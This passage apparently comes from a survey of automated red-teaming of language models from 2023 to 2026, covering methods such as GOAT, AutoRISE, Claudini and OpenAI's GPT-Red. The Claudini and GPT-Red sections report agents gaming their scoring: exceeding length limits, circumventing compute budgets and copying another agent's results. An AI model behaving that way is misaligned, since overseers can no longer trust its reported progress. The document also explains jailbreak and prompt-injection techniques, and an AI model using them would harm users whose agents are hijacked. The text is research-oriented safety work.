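The curious attacker kept moving on from questions that had worked, but it still drew toxic replies from a small model continuing film reviews about as often as an attacker trained in the ordinary way. It drew them more often from two models trained to follow instructions. Hong and colleagues suggested that successful test cases were harder to find for those targets, so exploring helped.

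Hong and colleagues also attacked Llama 2, which had given no toxic replies in Meta's own tests. An attacker with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier labeled toxic. This is weak evidence of a safety failure, because few people would call the examples in the paper toxic. In the first, Llama 2 politely tells the user that children cannot give their parents any kind of support, and the classifier gave this reply an 85% probability of being toxic. In another, it says that college football is not a real activity. These are bad answers, but the attacker may have learned mostly what confuses the classifier.

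### OpenAI's two stages

Novelty rewards steer the attacker away from what it has already tried but don't suggest what to try instead. Beutel and colleagues first had a language model propose attack goals and write a success criterion for each.

For prompt injections, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a few example goals and asked for hundreds more. Most were harmless, such as getting the target to mention that the user had won a car or to answer in the style of a pirate. For jailbreaks, a model took requests that Anthropic's human testers had written in 2022 and turned them into goals and criteria. The attacker received each goal as an instruction, together with a simple example attack that was unlikely to work. The judge, another language model, received the matching criterion as a yes-or-no question about the target's reply, and its probability of answering "yes" became the reward for success.

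The second stage trained the attacker by reinforcement learning to make a series of attempts at the same goal. After each attempt, the attacker learned whether it had worked and had to try something different. The reward for an attempt was a product:

R = R(success) × R(example) × R(variety) × R(length).

R(example) applied only to the first attempt and was higher if the attack stayed close in meaning to the example. Since the examples were varied, this kept the attacks varied across goals. R(variety) applied to later attempts and was higher the less they resembled earlier ones. R(length) favoured short attacks, because the attacker had learned to make attacks look new by adding arbitrary text. Beutel and colleagues multiplied the terms so that the attacker had to score well on all of them. A successful attack that copies the previous one gets almost no reward under a product, but would still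 get the full reward for success under a sum.

Measuring variety took some care. Two attacks can use the same trick on different subjects, and their embeddings will differ because of the subjects. Beutel and colleagues wanted variety in the tricks. They found the directions in which the embeddings of the goals varied and removed them from the embedding φ(p) of each attack p:

φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P,

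where P is the matrix that projects an embedding onto those directions. What remains should mostly reflect style. R(variety) was then 1 minus the similarity in style between the new attack and the earlier attempt most like it.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo. The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had not been trained to refuse. The experiments used separate goals for training and testing, with 1,102 test goals for injections and 654 for jailbreaks. Each attacker made ten attempts per test goal, and the table gives averages over all ten. Higher style scores mean more variety.

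| Attacker | Injections: success | Injections: style variety | Jailbreaks: success | Jailbreaks: style variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, no training | 2% | 0.78 | 1% | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | – | – | 96% | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven | – | – | 69% | 0.21 |
| Goals and examples, one attempt in training | 32% | 0.56 | 89% | 0.31 |
| Several attempts, rewarded for any variety | 42% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.38 |
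| Several attempts, rewarded for variety of style | 35% | 0.62 | 79% | 0.48 |

On jailbreaks, the full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of an attacker trained for success alone, but its style score was 0.48 rather than 0.05. DeepMind's strongest penalty had also preserved variety, but it reduced the success rate by about two thirds. The table has blanks because the older methods need one judge for all attacks, and no such judge exists for injections.

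Beutel and colleagues reported a large qualification to their jailbreak results. Half of the success reward came from the criterion for the specific goal, and half from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which detects harmful content of any kind. The attackers mostly learned to satisfy the classifier, and the jailbreak success rates in the table count any reply it flagged, even if the reply missed the specific goal. By the criteria for the specific goals, the attacker trained on one attempt succeeded 15% of the time and those trained on several attempts only 3%. For injections, the criterion was the only measure of success, so the 35% and 42% are much better evidence that the two-stage method works.

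The comparison with the curiosity-driven attacker is also uncertain. OpenAI trained each attacker three times and reported a success rate for the curiosity-driven one of 69%, plus or minus 42 percentage points across runs. Its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their variety scores. This casts as much doubt on the scores as on the attacker, and Beutel and colleagues called for better measures of variety. They also had anecdotal evidence that attackers fooled the judge less often when the criteria were narrower.

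### GOAT: several techniques in one conversation

All the attackers described so far in this section tried to fit an attack into a single message. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) argued that ordinary users seldom work this way. They ask, get a refusal or a disappointing answer, and follow up in the same conversation. The paper's Generative Offensive Agent Tester (GOAT), built at Meta, imitates these users.

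GOAT's attacker was a helpful-only model with no training in red-teaming. It relied on instructions describing seven attack techniques that Meta's researchers had collected from human testers and published work. The researchers could add another technique by describing it in plain language. Before each message, the attacker wrote an observation about the target's last reply, an assessment of progress towards the goal, and a strategy for the next message. The target saw only the message. Conversations could last up to five turns, and the attacker could combine techniques or switch between them. Against Llama 3.1 8B, successful conversations usually opened with an imaginary scenario and used a wider mix of techniques by the last turn.

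The attacker assessed its own progress, so GOAT needed a separate judge only after the conversation ended, to check every reply from the target. GOAT had ten conversations per goal and succeeded if any reply in them broke the rules. In the version published the following year, Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2025) reported success on 96% of goals for Llama 3.1 8B, 91% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 94% for GPT-4o. The judge had up to 50 replies per goal in which to find a violation, so these rates are not comparable with a success rate for single messages.

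The preprint is more informative about why the method worked. Attacks succeeded considerably more often with several turns than with one. GOAT also beat Crescendo, an earlier method that starts with an innocent topic and escalates gradually, when both used the same attacker model and at most five turns. The five-turn limit favoured GOAT because gradual escalation takes more turns. Pavlova and colleagues set it so that conversations would fit in Llama 2's context window, which held less text than any other target's.

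Newer models have replaced all the targets in this section. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) ranked one of its new models above every earlier Llama, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times. The success rates are useful for comparing methods within the same experiment, but they don't show how often the methods would work on a current model.

### What people still did

By the end of 2024, models had taken over more of the attack. PAIR's attacker decided how to change a failed attempt, and GOAT's attacker also chose among techniques. In OpenAI's method, a model proposed goals and wrote the test for each one. People designed the procedures, including the loops, the reward terms and the rules for keeping or discarding prompts. They also supplied most of the knowledge of how to attack, through PAIR's instructions and GOAT's seven techniques.

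OpenAI delegated the choice of goals only within limits. Its researchers specified six types of injection and gave GPT-4 Turbo examples to follow, and the jailbreak goals came from requests that people had already tried. It is unclear whether any of the trained attackers found a kind of attack that people didn't already know. The variety scores in Beutel and colleagues' experiments compare an attacker's attempts with one another, not with attacks known to human testers.

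On the day it released that study, OpenAI also published its white paper on human testers from outside the company. In it, Ahmad and colleagues credited them with four contributions:

- They discovered new risks. While testing GPT-4o's speech, for example, they found that the model would sometimes unintentionally imitate the user's own voice.
- They found ways around safeguards, such as the visual synonyms that defeated DALL-E's filters.
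- They had specialist knowledge. Scientists judged how well OpenAI's o1 models could design biological experiments, and other testers understood law, medicine or the politics of a particular region.
- They were independent of the company, which made the results more credible.

Much of this work then led to automated tests. When testers found gaps in DALL-E 3's safeguards, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on theirs and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system handled them properly. After testers noticed that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, OpenAI developed tests of whether a model could encrypt or compress a message for another model to read.

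Ahmad and colleagues hoped that better automation would let people focus on the most valuable work and spend less time reading unpleasant material, which can harm them psychologically. Pavlova and colleagues proposed a similar division of labor, in which software would test known risks at scale and people would explore new ones.

OpenAI supported its list with cases and did not compare human testers with an automated attacker, so the list doesn't show that models couldn't have found the same problems. The voice imitation is still a good example of a failure that the attackers of 2023 and 2024 were not built to find. Each needed a goal and a judge before it could start, and nobody would have written a judge for voice imitation without first suspecting that it could happen. A better attacker would not provide independence, because a company that tests its own model with another of its own models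 does not get an outside opinion.

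## 2025 to mid-2026: general models attack without special training, then devise new methods

The attacker models of 2023 and 2024 followed procedures that people had designed, mostly using tactics that people had written down. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether models had become capable enough in general to attack well without this help, and whether they could design the procedures themselves.

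### Reasoning models as attackers

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it replies, in text hidden from the other side of the conversation. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, tested whether such a model could plan and carry out a jailbreak by itself. Their attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, with no attack training and their refusals intact. Each attacker received a page of instructions and one harmful request, and had ten turns of conversation to get a target to answer it. The study used 70 requests and nine targets.

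Three language models scored each reply for harm from 0 to 5. Only the top score counted as a success, and the researchers reserved it for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. By that measure the attacks succeeded on 97% of requests. But this figure credits a request as soon as any attacker gets it past any target, so each request had 36 conversations in which to succeed. The rates for individual models vary much more:

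- By attacker, across all nine targets: DeepSeek-R1 90%, Grok 3 Mini 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 71%, Qwen3 235B 13%.
- By target, across all four attackers: DeepSeek-V3 90%, GPT-4o 61%, o4-mini 34%, Llama 3.1 70B 33%, Claude 4 Sonnet 3%, with the other four in between.

When the researchers sent the 70 requests to the targets directly, no target gave a top-scoring reply to more than three, so the conversations mattered a great deal. It is less clear whether the attackers' reasoning mattered, because the study included no attacker without it, and GOAT had already done well in 2024 with an ordinary helpful-only model.

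Qwen3 235B kept telling the target what it was planning, and it sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. It failed mostly because of these mistakes, not because it lacked knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped once they had succeeded, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to go on when it recognised what it had obtained. Only Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

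Hagendorff and colleagues also saw little creativity from the attackers beyond the tactics suggested in their instructions. The attackers flattered the target or built rapport in 85% of their messages and claimed an educational or research purpose in 69%, and both tactics came from those instructions. The study showed that a general model can carry out known tactics over a long conversation without special training, which makes jailbreaking inexpensive for people with no expertise.

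### The gap between attacker and target

Four attackers are too few to show whether attack skill rises with general capability. Panfilov and colleagues tested 22, the open models whose refusals they had removed, against up to 29 targets, for more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker used PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a method that rewrites requests with persuasion techniques. An attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the best method's result for each pair. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to psychology.

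An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Targets with higher scores were harder to attack. To combine the two effects, Panfilov and colleagues defined the capability gap as

δ = logit(a) − logit(t),

where a and t are the exam scores of attacker and target, and logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. They then fitted a line for each target:

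logit(success rate) = k × δ + b.

The median line had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, an attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the strongest one in the study, would succeed on about 68% of requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that also scores 62%, and 9% against one that scores 80%.

The researchers tested the idea on targets they had not used in the fit. A curve from the Qwen2.5 family came close to the observed success rates against Google's and OpenAI's reasoning models, all of which were more capable than any attacker in the study. The researchers also forecast that, if a human red-teamer is treated as an attacker who scores 89.8%, human attacks would succeed less and less often as models pass that level. This is a long extrapolation from language models following four fixed methods, and the researchers acknowledge that human testers carry what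 they learn from one attack to the next.

The three sizes of Llama 2 and the smallest Llama 3 did not fit the general trend, because they resisted even much more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Llama 2's training made it refuse too readily and that the Llama 3 model was trained to resist attacks. Later Llama models followed the trend again. Safety training can evidently outweigh a capability gap, and it probably explains much of the difference between Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 in the conversations with reasoning models.

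When PAIR was run with the same attacker throughout, using a better judge in the attack loop had surprisingly little effect on the chance that at least one of 25 attempts worked. More capable judges were only better at identifying the successful attempt. TAP may depend more on its judge because it uses the scores to decide which attempts to develop.

### What a correlation across models can show

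Because of this correlation, a developer who needs a better attacker can expect to get one by choosing a more capable model. For the same reason, each new strong open model makes systems already in use easier to attack, so Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting those systems when one is released.

The correlation can't show which ability makes a model better at attacking. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the exam than on the scientific and technical parts, which fits the idea that jailbreaking depends on persuasion. But models that do well on one part tend to do well on all of them, and a multiple-choice psychology test doesn't measure the ability to persuade. The researchers say the pattern doesn't establish a cause. To find one, someone would have to improve a single ability in a model without changing the others, then test whether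 the model attacked better.

The 600 pairs are also not fully independent evidence, because the 22 attackers came from five families, and models in a family share much of their training. All 22 used attack methods written by people, so the trend reflects skill at carrying out known methods. The strongest attacker was much less capable than the models of 2026.

A successful attacker does not strictly need high general capability either. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, describes attackers with only 1 billion parameters that, after reinforcement learning, jailbroke much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may miss such cases, but add that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones. There is good evidence that attack skill without special training rises with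 general capability, although Qwen3 235B shows that the relationship is loose for any particular model.

### AutoRedTeamer: adding attacks from the literature

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, March 2025) took a modest step towards automating the invention of attack methods, rather than only their execution. The system keeps a library of attacks, each written as a small program, and one agent adds to it. The agent searches an academic database for jailbreaking papers from the past year, scores them for novelty and reported success, and proposes attacks, some taken straight from one paper and others combining ideas from several. A model then writes the code for each attack, tests it on a small set of harmful requests, and revises it if it succeeds on fewer than 30% of them.

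Another agent uses the library. It can start from a harmful request or from the mere name of a risk, such as hate speech, in which case it writes its own test cases. For each test case it chooses an attack, or several in sequence, with the help of a memory that holds:

- earlier test cases and the attacks used on them, so that it can look up what worked on similar ones;
- the success rate, cost and number of uses of every attack, and how well attacks have worked in combination;
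- the attacks it has already applied to the current test case.

The library began with four attacks designed by people, including PAIR, and the agent added eight. On 240 requests, AutoRedTeamer succeeded 82% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 67% for the best earlier method. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet it succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 4% for PAIR and 5% for TAP. Against GPT-4o it succeeded 69% of the time, which was worse than the 76% for an earlier method, AutoDAN-Turbo.

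Zhou and colleagues also tested the two sources of attacks separately. The success rate against Llama 3.1 70B was 75% with only the human-made attacks, 78% with only the agent's, and 82% with both. The three-point difference between the human-made attacks and the agent's is about seven requests, which could be chance. The agent devised some of its attacks from logic puzzles and obscure cultural references, but many were human inventions it had found in papers, so the system automated keeping up with the literature more than inventing new attacks.

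### AutoRISE: rewriting the attack program

AutoRedTeamer could add attacks, but people had written the program that chose and ran them. In *AutoRISE* (April 2026), Microsoft researchers Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri let an agent rewrite that program as well. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, a single file containing a complete attack strategy: nine techniques, the rules for choosing among them, and the code that ran everything. In each cycle, the agent read the previous results, wrote down a guess about why attacks had succeeded or failed, changed the file, and ran it for five minutes. It kept the change if the score improved and otherwise went back to the previous version.

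The score was

S = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + categories + targets),

where success is the share of attempts that at least two of three judges counted as harmful. The other terms rewarded attacks that differed from one another and from recent cycles, and that worked across kinds of harm and across target models. The agent could not edit the scoring program.

The agent could also read the judges' explanations as well as their scores. In one run, the success rate fell to zero on settings that had earlier reached 59%. The agent learned from the explanations that the targets were writing dark fiction, which the judges rightly considered harmless. It changed the instructions for writing attacks, and the success rate recovered to 30%. PAIR's attacker also diagnosed failures, but only to reword one attack, whereas this agent's diagnosis changed how the system wrote all later attacks.

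Gautam and colleagues tested whether the freedom to rewrite code mattered by running the agent three times against GPT-4.1, for 30 cycles each time, with different limits on what it could change.

| What the agent could change | Mean success, last 13 cycles | Best cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% | 55% |
| Settings and written descriptions of techniques | 64% | 83% |
| Anything in the file | 79% | 85% |

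This comparison is weaker than it looks, because there was only one run of each kind and the best cycles of the two freer runs are almost equal. The unrestricted agent also had knowledge from earlier AutoRISE runs. In its second cycle it installed five techniques and several routing rules it already knew, and its success rate rose from 21% to 50%. The result shows that an agent does better when it can act on everything it knows, but it is weaker evidence of how well the agent would have discovered those techniques and rules from scratch.

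In the main experiment, the agent developed attacks against four older models in one run and against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini in another. The researchers distilled each run into a set of 200 prompts and sent them to 11 models. On the five models that neither run had attacked, the prompts from the run against older models succeeded 40% of the time on average, compared with 23% for the best of eight earlier collections. The whole project cost $116 in model use and took about 15 hours.

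Success rates were lower on the strongest models. The prompts developed against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini succeeded 12% and 27% of the time on those models, respectively. They succeeded 8.5% of the time on GPT-5.2, which the agent had not attacked, while no earlier collection of prompts exceeded 1.4% on that model.

In the run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the agent spent 100 cycles trying variations and ideas from recent papers, and its success rate stayed at a few percent. Then it wrote a technique that hid requests in a cipher, and later one that surrounded them with many examples. These two produced 97% of the successes. Gautam and colleagues call them structural inventions, but human researchers had already published closely related attacks, called bijection learning and many-shot jailbreaking. Panfilov and colleagues cite both papers. The outcome can't show whether the agent remembered these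 attacks or arrived at them independently. It did work out which technique suited which target, and it had to fix several failures before the cipher worked.

### Claudini: agents that write attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026), from researchers at MATS, Imperial College London and two institutes in Tübingen, is the most careful test of whether agents can do this kind of research. Its agents write algorithms that search for attacks, rather than writing the attacks themselves. This continues work that Zou and colleagues began in 2023 with their gradient-guided search for strings of tokens. The algorithms need access to the target's internals, so they can be used directly only on open models or by developers testing their own models.

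The algorithm receives a prompt and a target sequence, the text it should make the model produce. It searches for a short suffix x to add to the prompt, and tries to minimise the loss

L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | prompt with x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where tᵢ is the i-th token of the target sequence. The loss is low when the model is likely to write exactly that sequence. Nothing in it refers to harm or refusal, and no language model has to judge the result.

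The researchers collected 33 published algorithms, put them in a common format and measured how well each one did. An agent, usually Claude Code with Opus 4.6, then repeated four steps without supervision:

1. It read the existing algorithms and their results.
2. It proposed a new algorithm and wrote the code.
3. It submitted the code to a computing cluster, which ran it on a set of training problems.
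4. It studied the results, and the new algorithm joined the collection.

Every algorithm had the same limit on arithmetic operations, so an agent could not win by running its algorithm for longer. The researchers then tested the algorithms on problems the agent had not seen.

### Results on a safety classifier

In one experiment, the agent developed algorithms to make GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B pass harmful messages as safe. This open OpenAI model reads a message and decides whether it breaks a safety policy. The agent developed the algorithms on a single harmful query, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran the experiment twice, and the second agent could not see the first agent's work.

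| Algorithm | Success on 40 new queries | Loss on new queries | Loss on the training query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, second run | 80% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Opus 4.6, first run | 75% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| I-GCG (best earlier method) | 48% | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| MAC | 40% | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| TAO | 30% | 1.23 | 0.01 |

The earlier methods did almost perfectly on the training query and much worse on the new ones, so the agent's advantage was that its methods generalized better. For each run, *Claudini* reports the version with the highest success rate on those same 40 queries, which somewhat inflates the winners' scores. But the best of the 33 earlier methods benefited in a similar way, and the difference between 32 successes and 19 is too large for this effect to explain.

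### Results on models the agent had not used

In another test, the agent had to make models produce ten random tokens. Random sequences have no meaning to exploit, so an algorithm can only succeed by searching well. The agent ran 100 experiments on three models, and the researchers moved it to the next model when progress stalled. For comparison, they automatically tuned 25 of the earlier methods, giving each 100 trials with Optuna, a standard program for finding good numerical settings.

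The table gives average losses on new sequences. Lower is better, and the agent had never used the last two models.

| Algorithm | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B (new) | Llama-3-8B (new) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG with LSGM, best untuned | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| ADC, untuned | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
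| I-GCG, best tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Opus 4.6, version 53 | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
| Opus 4.6, version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The agent's algorithms had the best averages, and their lead carried over to Llama-3-8B. But an untuned method from 2024 was the best on Gemma-2-2B. On Llama-2-7B, the agent's algorithms lost to several earlier methods, even though the agent had run 44 of its 100 experiments on that model.

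The researchers then used the same algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta had trained to resist it. The attack had to make the model print a particular word instead of doing what the user asked. The best algorithms from Opus 4.6 succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded on 82%. The agent had developed its algorithms on other models, for a task that involved no prompt injection. However, the attacks consist of token numbers fed straight into the model, and some would change when converted to text and back, so an outsider who can only send text could not use all of them.

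### Agents from four developers

The researchers repeated the random-token experiment with agents running on GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and GLM-5.1, another Chinese model. These are the losses on Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Agent or method | Training sequences | New sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
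| Best earlier method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best earlier method, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |

Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.6 here and also succeeded on every test case against Meta-SecAlign-70B, so the ability was not limited to models from American companies. The ranking is less certain, because the models worked through three different coding tools and the table compares the best version each model produced. Luck and the choice of tool may explain part of the differences.

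GPT-5.5 also found a loophole in the task. Within eight attempts it noticed that the suffix was longer than the target sequence, so the search could start from a suffix that already contained that sequence. This trick gave the lowest losses, 0.09 and 0.04, but it was hardly a new search algorithm, and it did worse against Meta-SecAlign than the best tuned earlier method. The researchers told GPT-5.5 to stop using the trick and left it out of the main comparison.

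### Invention or recombination

To test how much the agents depended on the 33 algorithms they started with, the researchers repeated the experiment with only GCG, the original method of Zou and colleagues, in the library. The agents still had internet access. Opus 4.6's best training loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03.

Without the library, Opus 4.6 therefore still beat the best untuned method (3.78) but not the best tuned one (1.70). To do so, it relied on another published algorithm that it found online. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings. The study had no human comparison, and a person who knew only GCG and had the same number of experiments might also have fallen far behind the published methods. The result therefore shows that the agents depended on earlier work, but not that they depended on it more than people do.

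Version 82 of the agent's code combines a search procedure from one 2024 paper with a way of rescaling gradients from another. The agent reached it after dozens of changes to numerical settings. Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same combination, which is less surprising because both agents had read the same library. Most versions in every run only changed settings. The new ideas were mainly ways to free a stuck search, such as changing a few tokens at random after a period without progress. These are old techniques in optimisation, though the agent had to think of using them here.

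*Claudini* concludes that its agents produced nothing fundamentally new. It suggests that the set-up may be part of the reason, which is plausible but untested. An agent could only run a complete attack and look at the outcome, whereas a human researcher would stop halfway, inspect an odd failure and form an idea about it.

Recombination is the better description of what the agents did, but it is still research. Many of the 33 published methods are also variations on GCG that add momentum, change the order of the search or replace one scoring rule. The agents did the same kind of work and got better results, including when compared with a method that automatic tuning had already improved. They haven't produced anything comparable to the 2023 paper that turned jailbreaking a chatbot into a search guided by gradients. AutoRISE's record also suggests recombination, since its two most productive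 techniques closely resembled published ones.

### What people handed over, and what they kept

In AutoRISE and *Claudini*, an agent read earlier work, formed a hypothesis, wrote the code, ran the experiment and decided what to try next. People had now delegated a good part of method design, which is a research task.

Software could score each trial with little effort, as it could when models wrote test questions in 2022. Making this possible took skilled work by people, who chose the targets and the measure of success, collected and standardised the 33 algorithms, and set aside the test problems.

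The researchers also had to watch for cheating. In the first run against the safety classifier, Opus 4.6 ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions and began to exploit the scoring. It lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random starting points, and got around the compute budget by starting each run from the best suffix of the previous one. The training loss fell sharply, but performance on new queries did not improve. In the experiment without the library, GPT-5.5 detected a Claude agent using the same processors, looked up that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

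Held-out tests revealed the false progress in the first case, and a person noticed the copying in the second. An agent that designs attacks against a fixed score will also look for weaknesses in the score itself. A researcher who checked only the training loss would have reported the exploits as the best algorithms of the run.

*Claudini* nonetheless recommends that anyone proposing a new defence first run such agents against it. Specialists in adversarial machine learning have long held that a defence should be tested against attacks designed for it, because defences that stop standard attacks often fail against tailored ones. Experts used to have to design those attacks for each defence. The agents in *Claudini* ran on ordinary subscriptions costing between $20 and $200, plus five graphics processors.

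## July 2026: OpenAI trains an attacker at the scale of a production model

The agents in *AutoRISE* and *Claudini* were general coding agents that cost little to run and had not been trained to attack. In July 2026 OpenAI, by contrast, described an attacker model, GPT-Red, that it had trained by reinforcement learning with about as much compute as it had used for the same stage of training its recent products. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

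GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, which can make an AI agent send private data to an outsider. Developers had been training models by rewarding them for resisting attacks collected from human testers, prompted models or real incidents. These collections are small, so a model soon learns the attacks in them and stays vulnerable to others. OpenAI wanted a supply of new attacks that would get harder as its models improved.

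In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), OpenAI said it was using reinforcement learning to find attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser. Over the six months before GPT-Red, it trained a series of increasingly strong precursors and used their attacks to train its production models. Wallace and colleagues name GPT-5.2 as the first of these production models in their paper, but GPT-5.3 in their announcement.

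### Self-play on small models

GPT-Red learned by self-play. A year earlier, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had tested self-play on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, with each model playing both attacker and defender.

Each round began with a plain request, which was harmful half the time. The model, instructed to attack, rewrote harmful requests to look harmless and harmless ones to look suspicious, without changing whether they were actually harmful. The same model then replied as the defender, under different instructions and without seeing the reasoning behind the rewrite. A safety classifier decided which role had won. The attacker won if the defender gave a harmful reply or refused a harmless request, so the defender could not win by refusing everything.

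Without the terms for refusals, the game is

min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[r(y_A, y_D)],

where π_A and π_D are the strategies of attacker and defender, y_A is the attack, y_D is the reply, and r is a reward model's score for the reply, between −1 and 1. A reply that scores at least 0 counts as safe. Liu and colleagues proved that every reply is safe at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. The argument is short. The defender can always refuse, which scores 0, so in equilibrium its average score is at least 0. If some prompt still drew a reply below 0, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, and the game would not have been in equilibrium.

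Real training does not reach that point, and "safe" here means only that the reward model rates the response as safe. The measured gains were substantial but smaller than the theorem might suggest. On one collection of disguised harmful requests, attacks on the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 74% of the time before training, 51% after training on fixed attacks, and 37% after self-play. Against an attacker that plans over several turns, the success rate fell only from 76% to 66%.

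Self-play also made the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Once the defender learns to resist one tactic, the attacker has to look for another.

### What GPT-Red may change

OpenAI kept the basic idea but used separate models for the two sides and set the game in realistic agent tasks. Most of these were adapted from ordinary tasks that OpenAI uses to make its models more capable. The defender might be searching the web, reading email, calling a developer's software functions or fixing code. At some point in the task, training software pauses the defender and lets GPT-Red edit part of what the defender is about to read.

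GPT-Red is allowed to alter either one tool response (the text or image a tool returns to the agent) or a small set of unprivileged files. For example, it can replace one result when the agent searches the web, or change some of the market reports the agent has downloaded when it is making slides. It is not allowed to change the user's standing instructions to the agent or how the agent's tools work, because a stranger on the internet couldn't change those either.

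GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text of whatever it is about to alter. It can also send the defender a limited number of test queries. It sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, and it often sees the probability the defender gave to each token. This is more than most outsiders would get. The probabilities are useful because they can reveal that a failed attempt nearly worked.

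The training covered direct injections and jailbreaks as well, with different rewards.

| Kind of task | What the attacker writes | What earns the attacker a reward | What earns the defender a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | One tool response or a few files | Reaching its goal, such as leaking simulated private data | Ignoring the injection and finishing the user's task |
| Direct injection | One message with lower authority | Making the defender break an instruction with higher authority | Following the instruction |
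| Jailbreak | One or more turns of conversation | A reply close to the most harmful possible answer | Refusing, or helping in a safe way |

In the jailbreak tasks, Wallace and colleagues rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked the defender to translate or rearrange it, since these give the user nothing new. They also filtered out anything that did not look like a plausible conversation.

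### A tool for querying the defender

GPT-Red has a computer terminal and a tool for calling the defender. It writes an attack into a file and passes the file to the tool, which puts the attack in its assigned place, runs the defender, and returns what the defender did along with comments from judge models. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again. PAIR's attacker could also revise and retry its attacks in 2023, but GPT-Red decides how to search.

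In one task, the defender had to pick out the first European car brand in a message. GPT-Red wrote a short program that sent the defender five versions of an attack, five times each, and counted the wrong answers. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked once, so GPT-Red submitted one of the four. In another task, it worked out a secret PIN by using its queries to narrow down the possibilities. GPT-Red wrote its own search procedures in these cases, whereas people had written the ones for PAIR and TAP.

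### One round of self-play

Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The training software draws a task, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and a defender.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the response to a tool call, and a goal that makes sense there, such as getting the agent to send a password-like key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red works on an attack, testing drafts on the defender, and submits a final version. The software discards the test runs.
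4. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules, for example on format and length. If it doesn't, the attacker's reward is 0.
5. The software inserts the attack, and the defender carries on from that point.
6. The software works out both rewards.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

The zero reward in step 4 matters because a model trained to win will cheat if cheating is rewarded. An attack that relies on powers no real attacker has may succeed every time, but a defender learns nothing useful from it. The check gives such an attack no reward, however well it works.

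For indirect injections, the defender's reward depends on finishing the user's task as well as resisting the attack, so it has to use the web page or email while disregarding the instruction planted there. If its reward were simply the opposite of the attacker's, the defender could do well by ignoring everything it read, including the information it needed.

Despite the checks, attackers in these experiments often exploited ambiguous rules. In one case the defender was told not to use symbols or pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation. As in *Claudini*, an optimiser found weaknesses in the scoring as well as in the target. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by August the company had revised the grading for its direct-injection tests to make such exploits harder.

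### Why many defenders

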